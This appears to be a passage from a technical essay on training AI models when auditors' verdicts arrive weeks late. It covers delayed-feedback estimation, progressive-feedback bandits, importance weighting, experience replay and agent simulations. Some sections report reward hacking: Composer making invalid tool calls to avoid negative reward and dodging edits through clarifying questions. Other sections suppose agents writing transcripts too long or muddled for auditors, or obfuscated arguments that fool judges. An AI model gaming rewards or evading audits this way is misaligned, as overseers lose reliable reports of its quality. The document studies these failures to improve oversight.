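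A developer who knows only how many complaints arrived each week could do something similar by keeping one version of a model in use for much longer than complaints usually take to arrive. This could show which of two versions is better, but not which response to correct. In a bandit problem, the action's name is enough to identify what the feedback refers to, because the same few actions recur thousands of times. A 500-step debate almost never recurs, so the auditor's verdict needs an identifier that links it to the stored text.

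## Learning while verdicts are still pending

Even with an identifier on every episode, a developer who audits continuously always has a long list of cases without a verdict. Leaving these cases out of training is safe, but it keeps the policy weeks behind the evidence. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) describes the same dilemma in online advertising, between waiting long enough to learn whether a click led to a purchase and keeping the model up to date. The simplest way to avoid the wait is to count every action as fine until someone reports a fault, but this makes the policy look much better than it is.

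### The bias in treating silence as approval

Suppose 10% of an agent's actions are faulty, and reviewers find a quarter of the faults within three weeks and half within six. If a training program uses the record at three weeks and treats every action without a reported fault as approved, it calculates a fault rate of 2.5%. Out of 1,000 actions, it counts 25 as faulty and 975 as approved, and 75 of those approvals are wrong.

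If the same share of faults were missing for every kind of action, training would be slower but would still favour the right actions, because it depends on comparisons between them. With three quarters of faults missing, fault rates of 10% and 11% would look like 2.5% and 2.75%, and telling them apart would take about four times as many actions.

In practice, the share of faults not yet found varies, most obviously with the age of the action. Suppose the true fault rate is 10% and reviewers find the faults at a steady pace over twelve weeks. Week-old actions then show a fault rate of 0.8% and six-week-old actions show 5%, so the agent appears to keep improving even though nothing has changed. Training on this record will favour whatever the newest version of the policy does.

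The share of faults not yet found also depends on how hard they are to find. Faults in elaborate arguments are harder to find than faults in plain ones, so elaborate arguments looked sounder in the first month of audits.

### Modelling the fault and the delay together

The standard correction comes from advertising, where a *conversion* is a purchase or another action the advertiser wants. Conversions can happen up to a month after the ad. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) added a second model that predicts the delay. If more time has passed than the predicted delay, a user who hasn't converted counts as a "no". If it is too early to tell, the user is left out of the training data.

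For audits, a fault report takes the place of the purchase. Let p be the probability that an action is faulty, h(d) the probability density of a fault coming to light after a delay d, and H(e) the share of faults that reviewers have found by age e. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, write out the likelihood, which in this notation is

$$L=\prod_{\text{reported}}p_i\,h(d_i)\ \prod_{\text{silent}}\big(1-p_i\,H(e_i)\big)$$

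A reported case contributes the probability that the action was faulty and that the report came after the observed delay. A case with no report yet is either a good action, with probability 1 − p, or a faulty one that nobody has found, with probability p(1 − H(e)), so it contributes their sum, 1 − pH(e).

Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, so that the two factors become

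$$p\,\lambda e^{-\lambda d}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-p+p\,e^{-\lambda e}$$

Both p and λ can depend on the features of the case, and the program fits them by maximizing the probability of the whole record. If all actions are alike and three weeks old, and H is known to be 25%, the best estimate of p is 0.025/0.25 = 10%.

Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, fit a model of this type by alternating between two steps. The first estimates, for each silent case, the probability that a report will still come:

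$$w=\frac{p\,(1-H(e))}{1-p+p\,(1-H(e))}$$

The second step trains the predictor on each silent action as a fault with weight w and an approval with weight 1 − w. In the example, w is 0.075/0.975, or 7.7%, so the 975 silent actions count as 75 faults and 900 approvals. Adding the 25 reported faults gives 100 faults in 1,000 actions, which is the correct rate of 10%.

A new action has H = 0, so w = p. The program already predicts p, so the case has no effect on the predictor. As the action ages without a report, w falls towards zero and the case comes to count as an ordinary approval. After three weeks, its downward pull on the predicted fault rate is 23% as strong as that of a confirmed approval. To train a policy with a reward of 1 for a good action and 0 for a faulty one, the developer could give an action with no report yet a reward of 1 − w, which is 0.923 at three weeks, and replace this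 value when the verdict arrives.

This correction removes the bias but doesn't add evidence. The program still has only 25 fault reports, so comparing two kinds of action takes as long as before.

The estimated fault rate also depends on the assumed delay curve. A developer who knows that reviewers find half of all faults in six weeks, and assumes an exponential distribution, would expect them to find 29% in three weeks instead of 25%, and would estimate a fault rate of 8.5%. Yoshikawa and Imai point out that delays in advertising are often periodic rather than exponential. Their model learns the shape of the curve from the data, and it predicted conversions better than the exponential version on a real advertising dataset. Audit delays could well be just as irregular, for example if reviewers report once a week or check certain accounts only at the end of a quarter.

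Safari and colleagues were more concerned with speed, because the joint likelihood is slow to maximise. They fit the ordinary model that treats silence as a "no", estimate the delay curve, and then use the curve to correct the model's predictions. With a single kind of action, this amounts to dividing 2.5% by 25%.

Correcting for pending cases raised revenue substantially in live advertising. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) compared five training objectives, and Twitter's *improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* gives the live results. With revenue per thousand queries set at 100 for the uncorrected model, Chapelle's objective reached 137, and two simpler methods reached 154 and 155. The simpler methods record every ad as a failure immediately, add a success if the user engages later, and correct for the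 extra record. They need no delay curve, but they would help less with audits, because a new version of the policy would collect approvals for weeks before its first fault reports arrived.

### Faults that nobody ever finds

Safari and colleagues list the assumptions behind the delayed-conversion model. The model assumes that the true probability stays fixed over time, which fails for a policy in training unless the model treats each version, or group of versions, separately. It also assumes that a conversion is final, whereas an auditor may withdraw a finding. The most troublesome assumption for oversight is that almost all conversions happen within a known window, 30 days in their data. Applied to audits, this assumes that reviewers eventually find nearly every fault.

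We can't test this assumption with the likelihood, because p and the delay curve appear in it only as a product. Suppose 10% of actions are faulty, and reviewers find half of the faults within six weeks and never find the rest. Alternatively, suppose 5% are faulty and reviewers find all of them within six weeks. These cases could both produce a record in which reviewers have found faults in 2.5% of actions by three weeks, 5% by six weeks, and no more after that. More data would make the 5% estimate more precise but wouldn't help the developer distinguish between the two cases.

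From the record, the developer can estimate only the rate of faults that reviewers will eventually find and how long finding them takes. Estimating the total fault rate requires information from outside the record. Reviewers could plant known faults and count how many are found, although this measures detection only for faults that resemble the planted ones.

Recent records are ambiguous even when reviewers eventually find everything. In the payments example, a month of complaints was consistent with a fraud rate of either 2% or 20%. A model that assumes an exponential delay will still produce a single estimate, but that estimate depends as much on the assumed delay curve as on the data.

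### Podcasts judged on two months of listening

When a case has had no feedback yet, the delayed-conversion model uses only its age. But the wait often brings other evidence, such as a customer asking about a payment or a colleague having to patch the agent's code. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that learns from such partial outcomes. A later paper, also called *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), extended the method with a theory and a live test.

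Spotify, an audio streaming service, wanted to recommend new podcasts that people would keep listening to. In the 2023 version, the reward for a successful recommendation was the number of days on which the user listened to the show in the 59 days after first trying it. The median show scored 3.4 days, and the middle half of shows ranged from 2.6 to 4.6. If the system waits for this number, it can't use any feedback on a new show until the show is two months old.

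The program does see, day by day, whether each user has listened again. It combines these records with a *Bayesian filter*, a procedure that starts from a forecast and revises it as each observation arrives. The forecast covers a show's average listening on each of the 59 days. After the first ℓ days of one user's record, z, it becomes

$$\mu'=\mu+\Sigma_{:,1:\ell}\big(\Sigma_{1:\ell,1:\ell}+V_{1:\ell,1:\ell}\big)^{-1}\big(z_{1:\ell}-\mu_{1:\ell}\big)$$

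Here μ is the forecast before the update, Σ describes how the averages for different days rise and fall together from show to show, and V measures how much individual users differ from a show's average. If shows with many listeners on day 5 usually have many on day 50, a high day 5 average raises the forecast for day 50. The filter also tracks how uncertain each forecast remains.

McDonald and colleagues estimated μ, Σ and V from 200 older shows and tested the method on 200 newer ones, with 8.77 million listening records in total. Given enough listeners, eight days of data explained half of the variation between shows in the final reward, and a month explained 95%.

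The program uses Thompson sampling to choose which show to recommend. It draws a random value from its probability distribution for each show's reward, then recommends the show with the highest value. A show with a mediocre but uncertain forecast still gets recommended now and then, so the program doesn't drop it too early.

They compared this with three alternatives in simulations of 180 days built from the real records. All used the same sampling rule and differed only in the feedback:

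| Feedback used | Result |
|---|---|
| Full outcome only, after 60 days | Poor choices for the first two months |
| Whether the user returned the next day | As good as the filter for about a month, then stopped improving |
| All days as they arrive (the filter) | Closer to the last row than to the other two |
| Full outcome at once, which is impossible in practice | Best |

The next-day signal settled on a few shows that brought people back the next day but weren't the best over two months.

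In a further simulation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the oldest of 60 shows with a new one every day. Each show therefore left just as its first full outcomes arrived, too late for the program that waited for them to use what it learned about that show. That program did no better than the one using the next-day signal, and the filter had less than half the regret of either. A policy in constant training is in much the same position, because training has usually replaced the audited version by the time the audit ends.

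The filter's advantage came from data on older shows. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the learned values of μ, Σ and V with uninformative ones, the filter did about as badly as waiting for the final outcomes. The program has to learn from finished cases how early results predict final ones, because it can't learn this quickly enough while it waits.

### The live test

Spotify tested the method for two months on a shelf of recommended shows in its app, in an experiment with hundreds of millions of users. It compared the method with its existing model, which already optimized for listening over 60 days but learned only from users who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier. For newer shows, the existing model used a fixed default. Both versions multiplied the chance that a user would try a show by the number of days they would then be expected to listen. They differed only in how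 they estimated the number of days.

Users tried nearly 30% more recently released shows per recommendation seen, and the days and minutes they spent listening over the following 60 days both rose by more than 50% per recommendation. New listeners therefore listened on at least 15% more days on average, so the filter also led to more lasting discoveries. Recent shows appeared on users' screens barely more or less often than before, so the gain came from choosing better shows and matching them to the right people.

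Across all shows, days of listening per recommendation rose by 7% and minutes by more than 10%, while slightly fewer users tried a new show. These gains are smaller than those for newer shows because older shows already have complete outcomes.

These results support using partial outcomes instead of waiting for complete ones, but the experiment didn't test the rest of the method. The live version ranked shows by their average forecast, without deliberate exploration, and Spotify left the next-day signal out of the test. Spotify was also reporting on its own product, but the size of the experiment makes a chance result unlikely, and the company later introduced the method for all users.

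### What early signs are worth

Zhang and colleagues measure the usefulness of partial outcomes with the *Value of Progressive Feedback*. This is the amount of information (in the technical sense of mutual information) that partial outcomes add about an action's true average reward, beyond what the complete outcomes already show. In their model, where all uncertainty follows a normal distribution, it is

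$$\mathrm{VoPF}=\tfrac12\log\frac{\text{variance given complete outcomes only}}{\text{variance given complete and partial outcomes}}$$

Their upper bound on regret is the bound for a learner that waits, multiplied by exp(−VoPF). This factor is the ratio of the two standard deviations, so partial outcomes that halve the remaining uncertainty also halve the bound.

They illustrate this with one early sign and one final outcome whose correlation is ρ. Suppose n cases are complete and k are pending, and let σ² be the noise in a single case relative to the variation between actions. Then

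$$\mathrm{VoPF}=\tfrac12\log\frac{\sigma^2+n+k}{\sigma^2+n+k(1-\rho^2)}$$

The paper prints this for a single pending case, k = 1. If no case is complete yet and a great many are pending, the factor on the bound approaches √(1 − ρ²):

| Correlation of early sign and final outcome | VoPF | Share of the regret bound that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 87% |
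| 0.9 | 0.83 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 14% |

A correlation of 0.5 between the early sign and the outcome lowers the bound by only 13%, and halving the bound takes a correlation of 0.87. The podcast results were so good because a month of listening is half of the final outcome and strongly predicts the other half. If the early sign does not help predict the outcome, the learner has to wait the full delay no matter how many cases are pending.

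In simulations with a known answer, the filter's advantage over waiting rose and fell over time much as the Value of Progressive Feedback did. Both dropped sharply when the first complete outcomes arrived. The Value of Progressive Feedback depends only on the problem, not the learner, so a developer can estimate it from finished cases before relying on early signs.

### Early signs in an audit

This method probably suits a payment agent, which handles many similar payments. A customer's query in the first week is some evidence that a fraud report will follow in the sixth. The developer would need records of past payments that include both the early queries and the final findings. There would be no such records for a new kind of payment, so the filter would do little better than waiting.

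The audited debate fits less well because each debate is unique and gets only one audit, whereas a podcast gets thousands of listeners, whose records average out. The developer would have to pool debates by type, such as those that assert a lemma without proof, and learn what early signs mean for each type. Even measuring the correlation takes a lot of work. Finishing 100 audits takes 25,000 hours, and if the true correlation is 0.5, the estimate is still uncertain by about 0.15 either way.

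The auditor's progress is always available as an early sign. Suppose 30% of such arguments contain a single false step, equally likely to be any of the 500, and an auditor checks 80 steps in order each 40-hour week. If the first week turns up nothing, the probability that the argument contains a false step falls from 30% to 26%. After three clean weeks, it is 18%. These figures come from the formula for the weight w, with the share of steps checked in place of H.

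The developer can also ask the auditor to report the first false step as soon as they find it. The auditor reaches that step, step 212, after 106 hours, in the third week. It is enough to fail the debate, so reporting it immediately brings the verdict forward by more than three weeks without adding any work.

Apart from the auditor's progress, an obfuscated argument may give no early sign, because a colleague who reads it during the audit will probably find it as convincing as the judge did. The correlation is then close to zero, and so is the Value of Progressive Feedback. Early signs can also mislead, as the first month's approvals did for the elaborate arguments. A filter would learn to discount those approvals once it had enough finished audits of elaborate arguments, but it would have to wait a year for those audits.

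The podcasts in these tests stayed the same whatever the filter predicted, but a policy changes in response to its rewards. If the developer rewards version 900 for early signs that predicted good verdicts on version 100, training may produce those signs without the quality they used to indicate. The signs would then predict verdicts less well, and the developer would find out only when the audits of version 900 arrived.

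## Immediate rewards and late verdicts in one training run

Training rarely stops during an audit. The fast judge keeps scoring new answers and the algorithm keeps learning from the scores, so a fault that the judge scores highly becomes more common while the auditor is still reading. The late verdict then has to reverse this increase while immediate rewards continue to reinforce the fault. A policy with only two possible answers shows how large the problem can be.

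### A fault that grows during the audit

Suppose a model can answer a question honestly or in a flawed but persuasive way. The fast judge scores the flawed answer 1 and the honest one 0. A later audit subtracts an average of 2 from flawed answers' scores and nothing from honest ones, so a flawed answer's total reward averages −1.

The policy has a single adjustable number, the logit θ, which sets the flawed answer's share, p:

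$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

In the policy gradient, a flawed answer's reward is multiplied by 1 − p and an honest answer's by −p. There is no baseline, so honest answers earn 0 and have no effect. Flawed answers make up a share p of the batch, and the expected push on the logit is

$$p\times 1\times(1-p)$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, each update adds a tenth of this push to θ. At a share of 10%, the push is 0.09. If we treat the updates as a continuous process and write o for the odds p/(1 − p), the number of updates needed to go from 10% to 90% is

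$$N=\frac{1}{0.1}\Big[\,2\ln o+o-\frac1o\,\Big]_{o=1/9}^{o=9}\approx 266$$

The share takes 68 updates to go from 10% to 20%, only about 130 to go from 20% to 80%, and another 68 to reach 90%. If auditors had reported instantly, every update would have lowered the share instead of raising it, and after 266 updates it would have been 3%.

### What the first verdicts do

Now suppose that every audit takes 266 updates, so the first verdicts arrive just as the flawed answer reaches 90%. They concern answers from the original policy, only 10% of which were flawed. If q is that old share and w the weight on each verdict, the verdicts add a push of

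$$-2\,q\,w\,(1-p)$$

With q = 0.1, p = 0.9 and no correction (w = 1), this is −0.02. The immediate rewards on fresh answers add +0.09, so the total is +0.07 and the fault keeps growing. The full importance weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which changes −0.02 to −0.18 and the total to −0.09, the same total that immediate audits of the current policy would give. If the developer caps the weights at 1, the total is +0.07 again.

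The table follows each case further, ignoring random noise. Every answer gets an audit, and each verdict arrives 266 updates after its answer.

| Old verdicts | Push at update 266 | Highest share of flawed answers | Share back to 50% | Share back to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None arrive | +0.09 | Still rising | Never | Never |
| Uncorrected | +0.07 | 94% | Update 610 | Update 630 |
| Weights capped at 1 | +0.07 | 94% | Update 640 | Update 770 |
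| Full weights | −0.09 | 90% | Update 400 | Update 530 |

The plot shows the share of flawed answers to the nearest 10%.

```
N = no verdicts   U = uncorrected   C = capped at 1   F = full weights
* = all four cases

100% |                    N    N    N    N    N    N
 90% |               *    UC   UC
 80% |          *
 70% |                              C
 60% |                              U
 50% |                    F
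 40% |
 30% |     *
 20% |                                   C
 10% |*                        F    F         C
  0% |                                   UF   UF   UCF
     +--------------------------------------------------
      0    100  200  300  400  500  600  700  800  900
                          updates
```

With full weights, the share falls along the same curve it climbed, because the penalty of 2 is twice the reward of 1. Undoing the growth therefore takes as many updates as the audit did. In the other two cases, the share keeps rising until about update 390. By then, the verdicts arriving are for a policy that gave flawed answers almost half the time, and there are enough of them to outweigh the immediate rewards.

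Uncorrected verdicts eventually push the policy too far. By update 650 the current policy almost never gives the flawed answer, but the verdicts now arriving concern versions that gave it more than 90% of the time. Each verdict still counts once, so they keep pushing the logit down by almost 0.2 per update. Around update 900 the flawed answer's share is about 10⁻²⁰, compared with 2% under full weights. This does no harm in the model, where the flawed answer is worse. But if the auditor later withdrew the finding, ordinary training could not bring the answer back, because the policy would never produce it again. In a neural network, such pushes can also damage other behaviour, as the collapses on frozen data suggest.

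The uncorrected result depends on the missing baseline. Suppose the developer subtracts the old policy's average verdict, −0.2, so that each approved honest answer counts as +0.2. The honest answers, which make up 90% of the old batch, then push the logit down by 0.16. The total becomes −0.09, the same as with full importance weights, but only because 10% and 90% are symmetrical. If the developer uses both the baseline and importance weights capped at 1, the total is still +0.05, because honest answers have become rare and their weights are only 0.11.

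### Caps protect training and the fault

The conflict between stability and correction is hard to avoid, because a fault's importance ratio rises as the fault grows, and caps and clipping rules exist to limit large ratios. In this model, any cap below 4.5 leaves the flawed answer growing when the first verdicts arrive. VCPO's cap of 8 would be high enough, giving a total push of −0.07. Delay-Adapted PPO would not be enough on its own, because it gives such a verdict a weight of 1 at the first update.

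Caps help here because they limit only weights above 1. When the flawed answer has become rarer, its small weight still applies, so the logit doesn't overshoot. In the plot, the logit with capped weights turns late but then falls at the right speed.

A weight of 9 is also easier to manage than usual because it applies to a single choice rather than a whole response. A developer could keep the cap for ordinary data and allow a higher one for confirmed faults, applied only to the step the auditor named. The higher cap would make each mistaken finding more damaging, so it suits findings that a second auditor has checked.

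### Auditing a fraction, and then stopping

So far, auditors have reviewed every answer. If they review a random fraction f, the total push at update 266 with full weights is

$$0.09-0.18f$$

This is zero when f is one half. If auditors review one answer in ten, the total is +0.07, and the fault grows even with correct importance weights. The immediate reward applies to every flawed answer but the penalty applies to only a tenth of them, so a flawed answer earns an average of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

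The developer can restore the balance by dividing each penalty by f. If one answer in ten is audited, the penalty for an audited flawed answer rises from 2 to 20. This corrects the average update but makes the verdicts' contribution to it about ten times as noisy. If auditors pick suspicious answers more often, the developer has to record each answer's chance of selection and divide its penalty by that chance. Answers with no chance of selection still get no correction.

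The fault also returns if the verdicts stop, because the judge still gives flawed answers a reward of 1. If the verdicts stop at update 530, when full weights have brought the share of flawed answers back to 10%, the share returns to 90% after another 266 updates. If they stop at update 900, when the share is down to 2%, returning to 90% takes about 630 updates. A single round of audits therefore only postpones the fault unless the developer also corrects the judge or stops rewarding the kind of answer the auditors rejected.

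### A new version every five hours

Companies that train on live use can avoid most of this problem by choosing feedback that arrives quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, does this with its coding model, Composer. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' conversations with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests for regressions. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users. The cycle takes about five hours.

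Most users react within an hour of an edit, so the feedback usually belongs to the version in training or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues say they want the data fully or almost fully on-policy for two reasons. The objective is noisy and takes large batches to improve even with on-policy data, and older data would add to the difficulty. Older data would also make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. This happens in the two-action model when uncorrected verdicts keep penalising an answer that no longer appears.

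At this pace, a six-week audit would end about 200 versions later. The company doesn't state how many updates go into each version, so we can't compare the delay directly with the 256 or 1,024 updates in the earlier experiments.

In a test on live users, edits by the improved Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to exploit gaps in the loop. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

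This is a harder version of the problem with partial audits. Dividing penalties by the chance of an audit works if the developer sets that chance, but if the model's actions affect it, training can increase the share of answers that go unreviewed. An agent that learned to write transcripts too long or muddled for auditors to finish would benefit in the same way Composer did from its broken calls.

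In another case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Editing rates fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Monitoring caught this problem while the loop was still running, and catching it would be much harder with a six-week delay.

Cursor expects user feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks in the background. Users may return only every few hours, but they will then judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Jackson and colleagues call this feedback crisper and say they are adapting the training loop to it.

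### Mixing old answers into fresh batches

A developer with late verdicts has to train on old and fresh answers in the same run. Yang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for language models as almost entirely on-policy, but several groups have recently tried to save computation with *experience replay*, which stores past answers and trains on them again. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* finds that using only fresh data is wasteful when generating answers takes a lot of computation. With audits, review takes the most resources, which is a stronger reason to reuse old answers.

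How the old answers are added to the batch seems to matter more than whether they are added. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, kept every fresh answer that carried a training signal and added half as many old ones, so a third of each batch was old. They discarded answers after ten training steps and favoured those with the largest advantages, positive or negative. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation across runs.

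| Model | GRPO, fresh data only | Fresh batch plus old answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.18 ± 0.19 | 11.79 ± 0.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.86 ± 0.10 | 16.46 ± 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.77 ± 0.98 | 29.43 ± 2.25 |

All three models improved, though the gain on the largest is within the spread between runs. When the group instead drew the whole batch from one pool of old and fresh answers, the 4-billion-parameter model did worse than with fresh data alone. The group did not correct the bias from old data. The usual clipped ratio limits its influence, but the update is no longer an unbiased estimate of the current policy's gradient.

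Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) tested reusing old data without such limits in *ReFlow*. When they filled a fixed share of each batch with answers from the previous step, Qwen3-4B learned more slowly and its final performance was lower. In their own system, reused answers can make up at most half of a batch, can be at most one version old, and count half as much as new ones, so they make up at most a third of the update. Training was 1.07 to 2.06 times as fast as in the systems they compared it with, and the model reached similar rewards.

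They also derive how much weight old data should get. Let v_F be the variance of the gradient estimate from unused data, v_R the variance of the estimate from reused data, and Δ a limit on the bias of the reused data. The share of the update that minimises their bound on the error is

$$\alpha=\frac{v_F}{v_F+v_R+\Delta^2}$$

unless this exceeds the reused data's share of the batch, which then serves as the limit. If the two estimates are equally noisy and the old data has no bias, old data should make up half of the update. If its squared bias is nine times the variance, the share falls to 1/11. It never falls to zero, so under these assumptions a little old data always helps.

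One of the assumptions is that the fresh data has no bias. That is reasonable for mathematics problems with a known answer, but it fails when the fast judge rewards a persuasive fault. In the two-action model, fresh data gives a push of +0.09 when the correct push is −0.09. If the fresh estimate has a bias of B, and full importance weights have removed the bias from the audited data, the same calculation gives

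$$\alpha=\frac{v_F+B^2}{v_F+B^2+v_R}$$

Larger fresh batches reduce v_F but not B². A huge fresh batch makes old data almost worthless if the judge is accurate. If the judge is biased, audited data stays useful no matter how many fresh answers the developer generates, because those answers don't include what the audit found.

Other groups have tested which answers to keep and how many:

- *ExGRPO* (2025) compared several shares of old data and did best when it made up half of each batch.
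- *RLEP* (2025) adds only old answers that a check has confirmed as correct, and compares them with fresh ones in a single group. Late audits would supply some such successes, but much of their value lies in the faults they find.
- *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) fills part of each batch with recent stored answers and corrects them with the recorded probabilities of the policy that wrote them.

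A shared group like RLEP's is risky for late verdicts. Suppose four fresh answers to a question consist of three flawed ones that the judge scores 1 and an honest one that it scores 0. Their average is 0.75, so each flawed answer has an advantage of +0.25. If the developer adds an old flawed answer whose total reward after the audit is −1, the average drops to 0.4 and the advantage of each fresh flawed answer rises to +0.6. The bad verdict penalises the old wording, but training now reinforces the fresh flawed answers more strongly, because they haven't been audited and their scores are further above the average.

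Results from a different kind of model also support keeping the groups separate. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) trained diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in stages, on a mixture of their own answers and better ones from outside. When both kinds shared one baseline in a Sudoku task, the model's own answers got negative advantages throughout and grew shorter until training collapsed. Answer length remained stable when each source was processed separately. Audited and unaudited answers can differ in average reward in the same way, although the outside answers in this experiment were not old answers by the same model.

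### Rules that would discard a late verdict

Most replay methods discard old data or sample it less often. An answer whose verdict takes six weeks would exceed Yoo's ten-step limit and ReFlow's one-version limit long before the verdict arrived. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more gradual and lets an answer's priority decay exponentially with age. In *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning system for robots that fold clothes, each set of old attempts loses 2% of its remaining sampling share per training iteration. At one iteration for each Cursor version, six weeks would be 200 iterations, and a set would end with less than 2% of its original share.

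These rules make sense when the reward was known from the start, because the model has already had the chance to learn from it. A late verdict is new information about an old answer, so the developer could decide what to forget based on the time since the verdict arrived, and use importance weights to account separately for the change in policy.

*Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) comes closer to this. It stores the state of the policy that produced each group of answers and decides whether to reuse the group based on how far the current policy has drifted from that state. It separately ranks groups by how much the policy can still learn from them. An old verdict could therefore still be used if the relevant behaviour had barely changed. But if a fault has gone from 10% to 90%, the policy has drifted a long way, so a strict limit on drift would exclude the verdict for the same reason that a cap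 would weaken it.

### Asking the old question again

The developer can also keep the question, discard the old answer and generate a new one with the current model. The new answer is on-policy, so it needs no importance weight.

Baroian and Berger (2026), in *Prompt Replay*, reused mathematics problems during training. After each step, they stored the problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Later batches could take up to three quarters of their problems from this store, starting with those closest to a 50% success rate. They waited at least ten steps before reusing a problem and reused it at most 15 times. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B improved faster at first than with standard training but ended at about the same accuracy. Baroian and Berger attribute the plateau to settings that reused problems too aggressively.

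The comparison with audits fails here because a program checked all the new answers. If each new answer needs another six-week review, the model will have changed again before the result arrives, and the new answer will be as stale as the old one. Asking again removes staleness only if the second review is much faster than the first.

When it is, the gain can be very large. In the two-action model at update 266, nine in ten new answers are flawed, compared with one in ten of the old ones. The table compares what a single verdict contributes to the push.

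| | Old answer, full weight | New answer, reviewed at once |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is flawed | 10% | 90% |
| Contribution if flawed | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Average contribution | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Variance | 0.2916 | 0.0036 |

The averages are the same, but the variance from old answers is 81 times as high, so one new verdict gives as precise an estimate as 81 old ones. The old verdicts need no further work, though. If the developer already has 1,000 of them, about 12 new reviews would give the same precision.

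A second review is often easier because the auditor knows what to look for. In the audited debate, checking a new argument that relies on the false claim from step 212 might take half an hour. As with resets, a program can do some of the checking if the first audit established the correct answer. But if a model defends the same conclusion with different assumptions, the audit may take the full 250 hours again.

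A developer would also have to select questions by audit results rather than by the fast judge's approval rate. In the two-action model, that judge approves 90% of the answers, so Baroian and Berger's rule would drop the question from the store as too easy.

The old transcript shows that the earlier model made a mistake, but not whether the current model still makes it. Before training on the old verdict, the developer could ask the current model each old question a few times to see whether a correction is necessary.

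### Agents that meet the consequences weeks later

Two simulations from late 2026 test what happens when an agent's choices have consequences days or weeks later. In both, that time passes only on a simulated clock.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) puts language models in charge of buying produce for a wholesaler over 90 simulated days. In some versions, a customer who receives too little quietly reduces later orders. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, that customer's order volume falls by two thirds. The agent can prevent this by paying for automatic emergency purchases. The agent starts a new conversation each morning, so its only information about earlier days comes from its notebook and the business records.

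Across 859 scored runs by 16 leading models, only three models earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 per quarter. GPT-6 Astra did best, with $7,749. Recognising a delayed effect did not guarantee acting on it. Short deliveries drove customers away in 323 runs. The models linked the falling orders to their own shortfalls in writing in 69 of these runs, and they also protected all six customers within three days in only 12 of those 69.

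These runs left the models' weights unchanged. In a separate experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained a small set of weights added to Qwen3.8-27B. They first tried an immediate reward, which scored individual decisions about restocking one product. The score rose but profit over the 90 days fell, because purchases share delivery fees, storage and cash. This is a practical case of the conflict in the two-action model, where the immediate score rewards behaviour that the later result penalises.

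They settled on restoring the simulator to a morning between days 60 and 85 of an archived run by another model and having Qwen play the rest of the quarter four times. Each continuation received a reward of 1 if it finished with more profit than the archived run and 0 otherwise. The simulator could compute the final profit before the next update, so the feedback had no arrival delay, even though consequences could come up to 30 simulated days after a decision.

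Training lasted only four updates, each on 16 continuations. On a business the model had never seen, with the same instructions, it withdrew customers' protection 5.8 times per quarter before training and 1.0 times after. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in twelve to one in twelve. Average profit improved by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the financial gain is uncertain. The trained model still lost $4,495 per quarter.

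The group fine-tuned an earlier model, Qwen3.6-35B, to imitate 65,235 tool calls from the most profitable archived runs. The fine-tuned model failed to finish 17 of 24 test continuations, mostly because of malformed tool calls, and never beat the archived run. This result can't be fairly compared with reweighting old transcripts by late verdicts, because the group used plain imitation with a different base model and different instructions, and the transcripts lacked the original models' private reasoning. It does show that good actions from old runs can be of little use to a model that can't reproduce the reasoning behind them.

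*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays several weeks of real news, market prices and social media posts. The agent's tasks include warning of news before a market reacts and recommending posts that will become popular. The results of these two tasks appear within hours of simulated time, and the agent can use them in two ways. It can keep a daily record of its decisions and their outcomes, or three copies can run in parallel while the system accepts only the decisions of the copy that has done best so far. Neither method trains the weights, so a new lesson can affect the agent's next decision without an importance ratio, but it lasts only as long as the record stays in the agent's context or the best copy keeps running.
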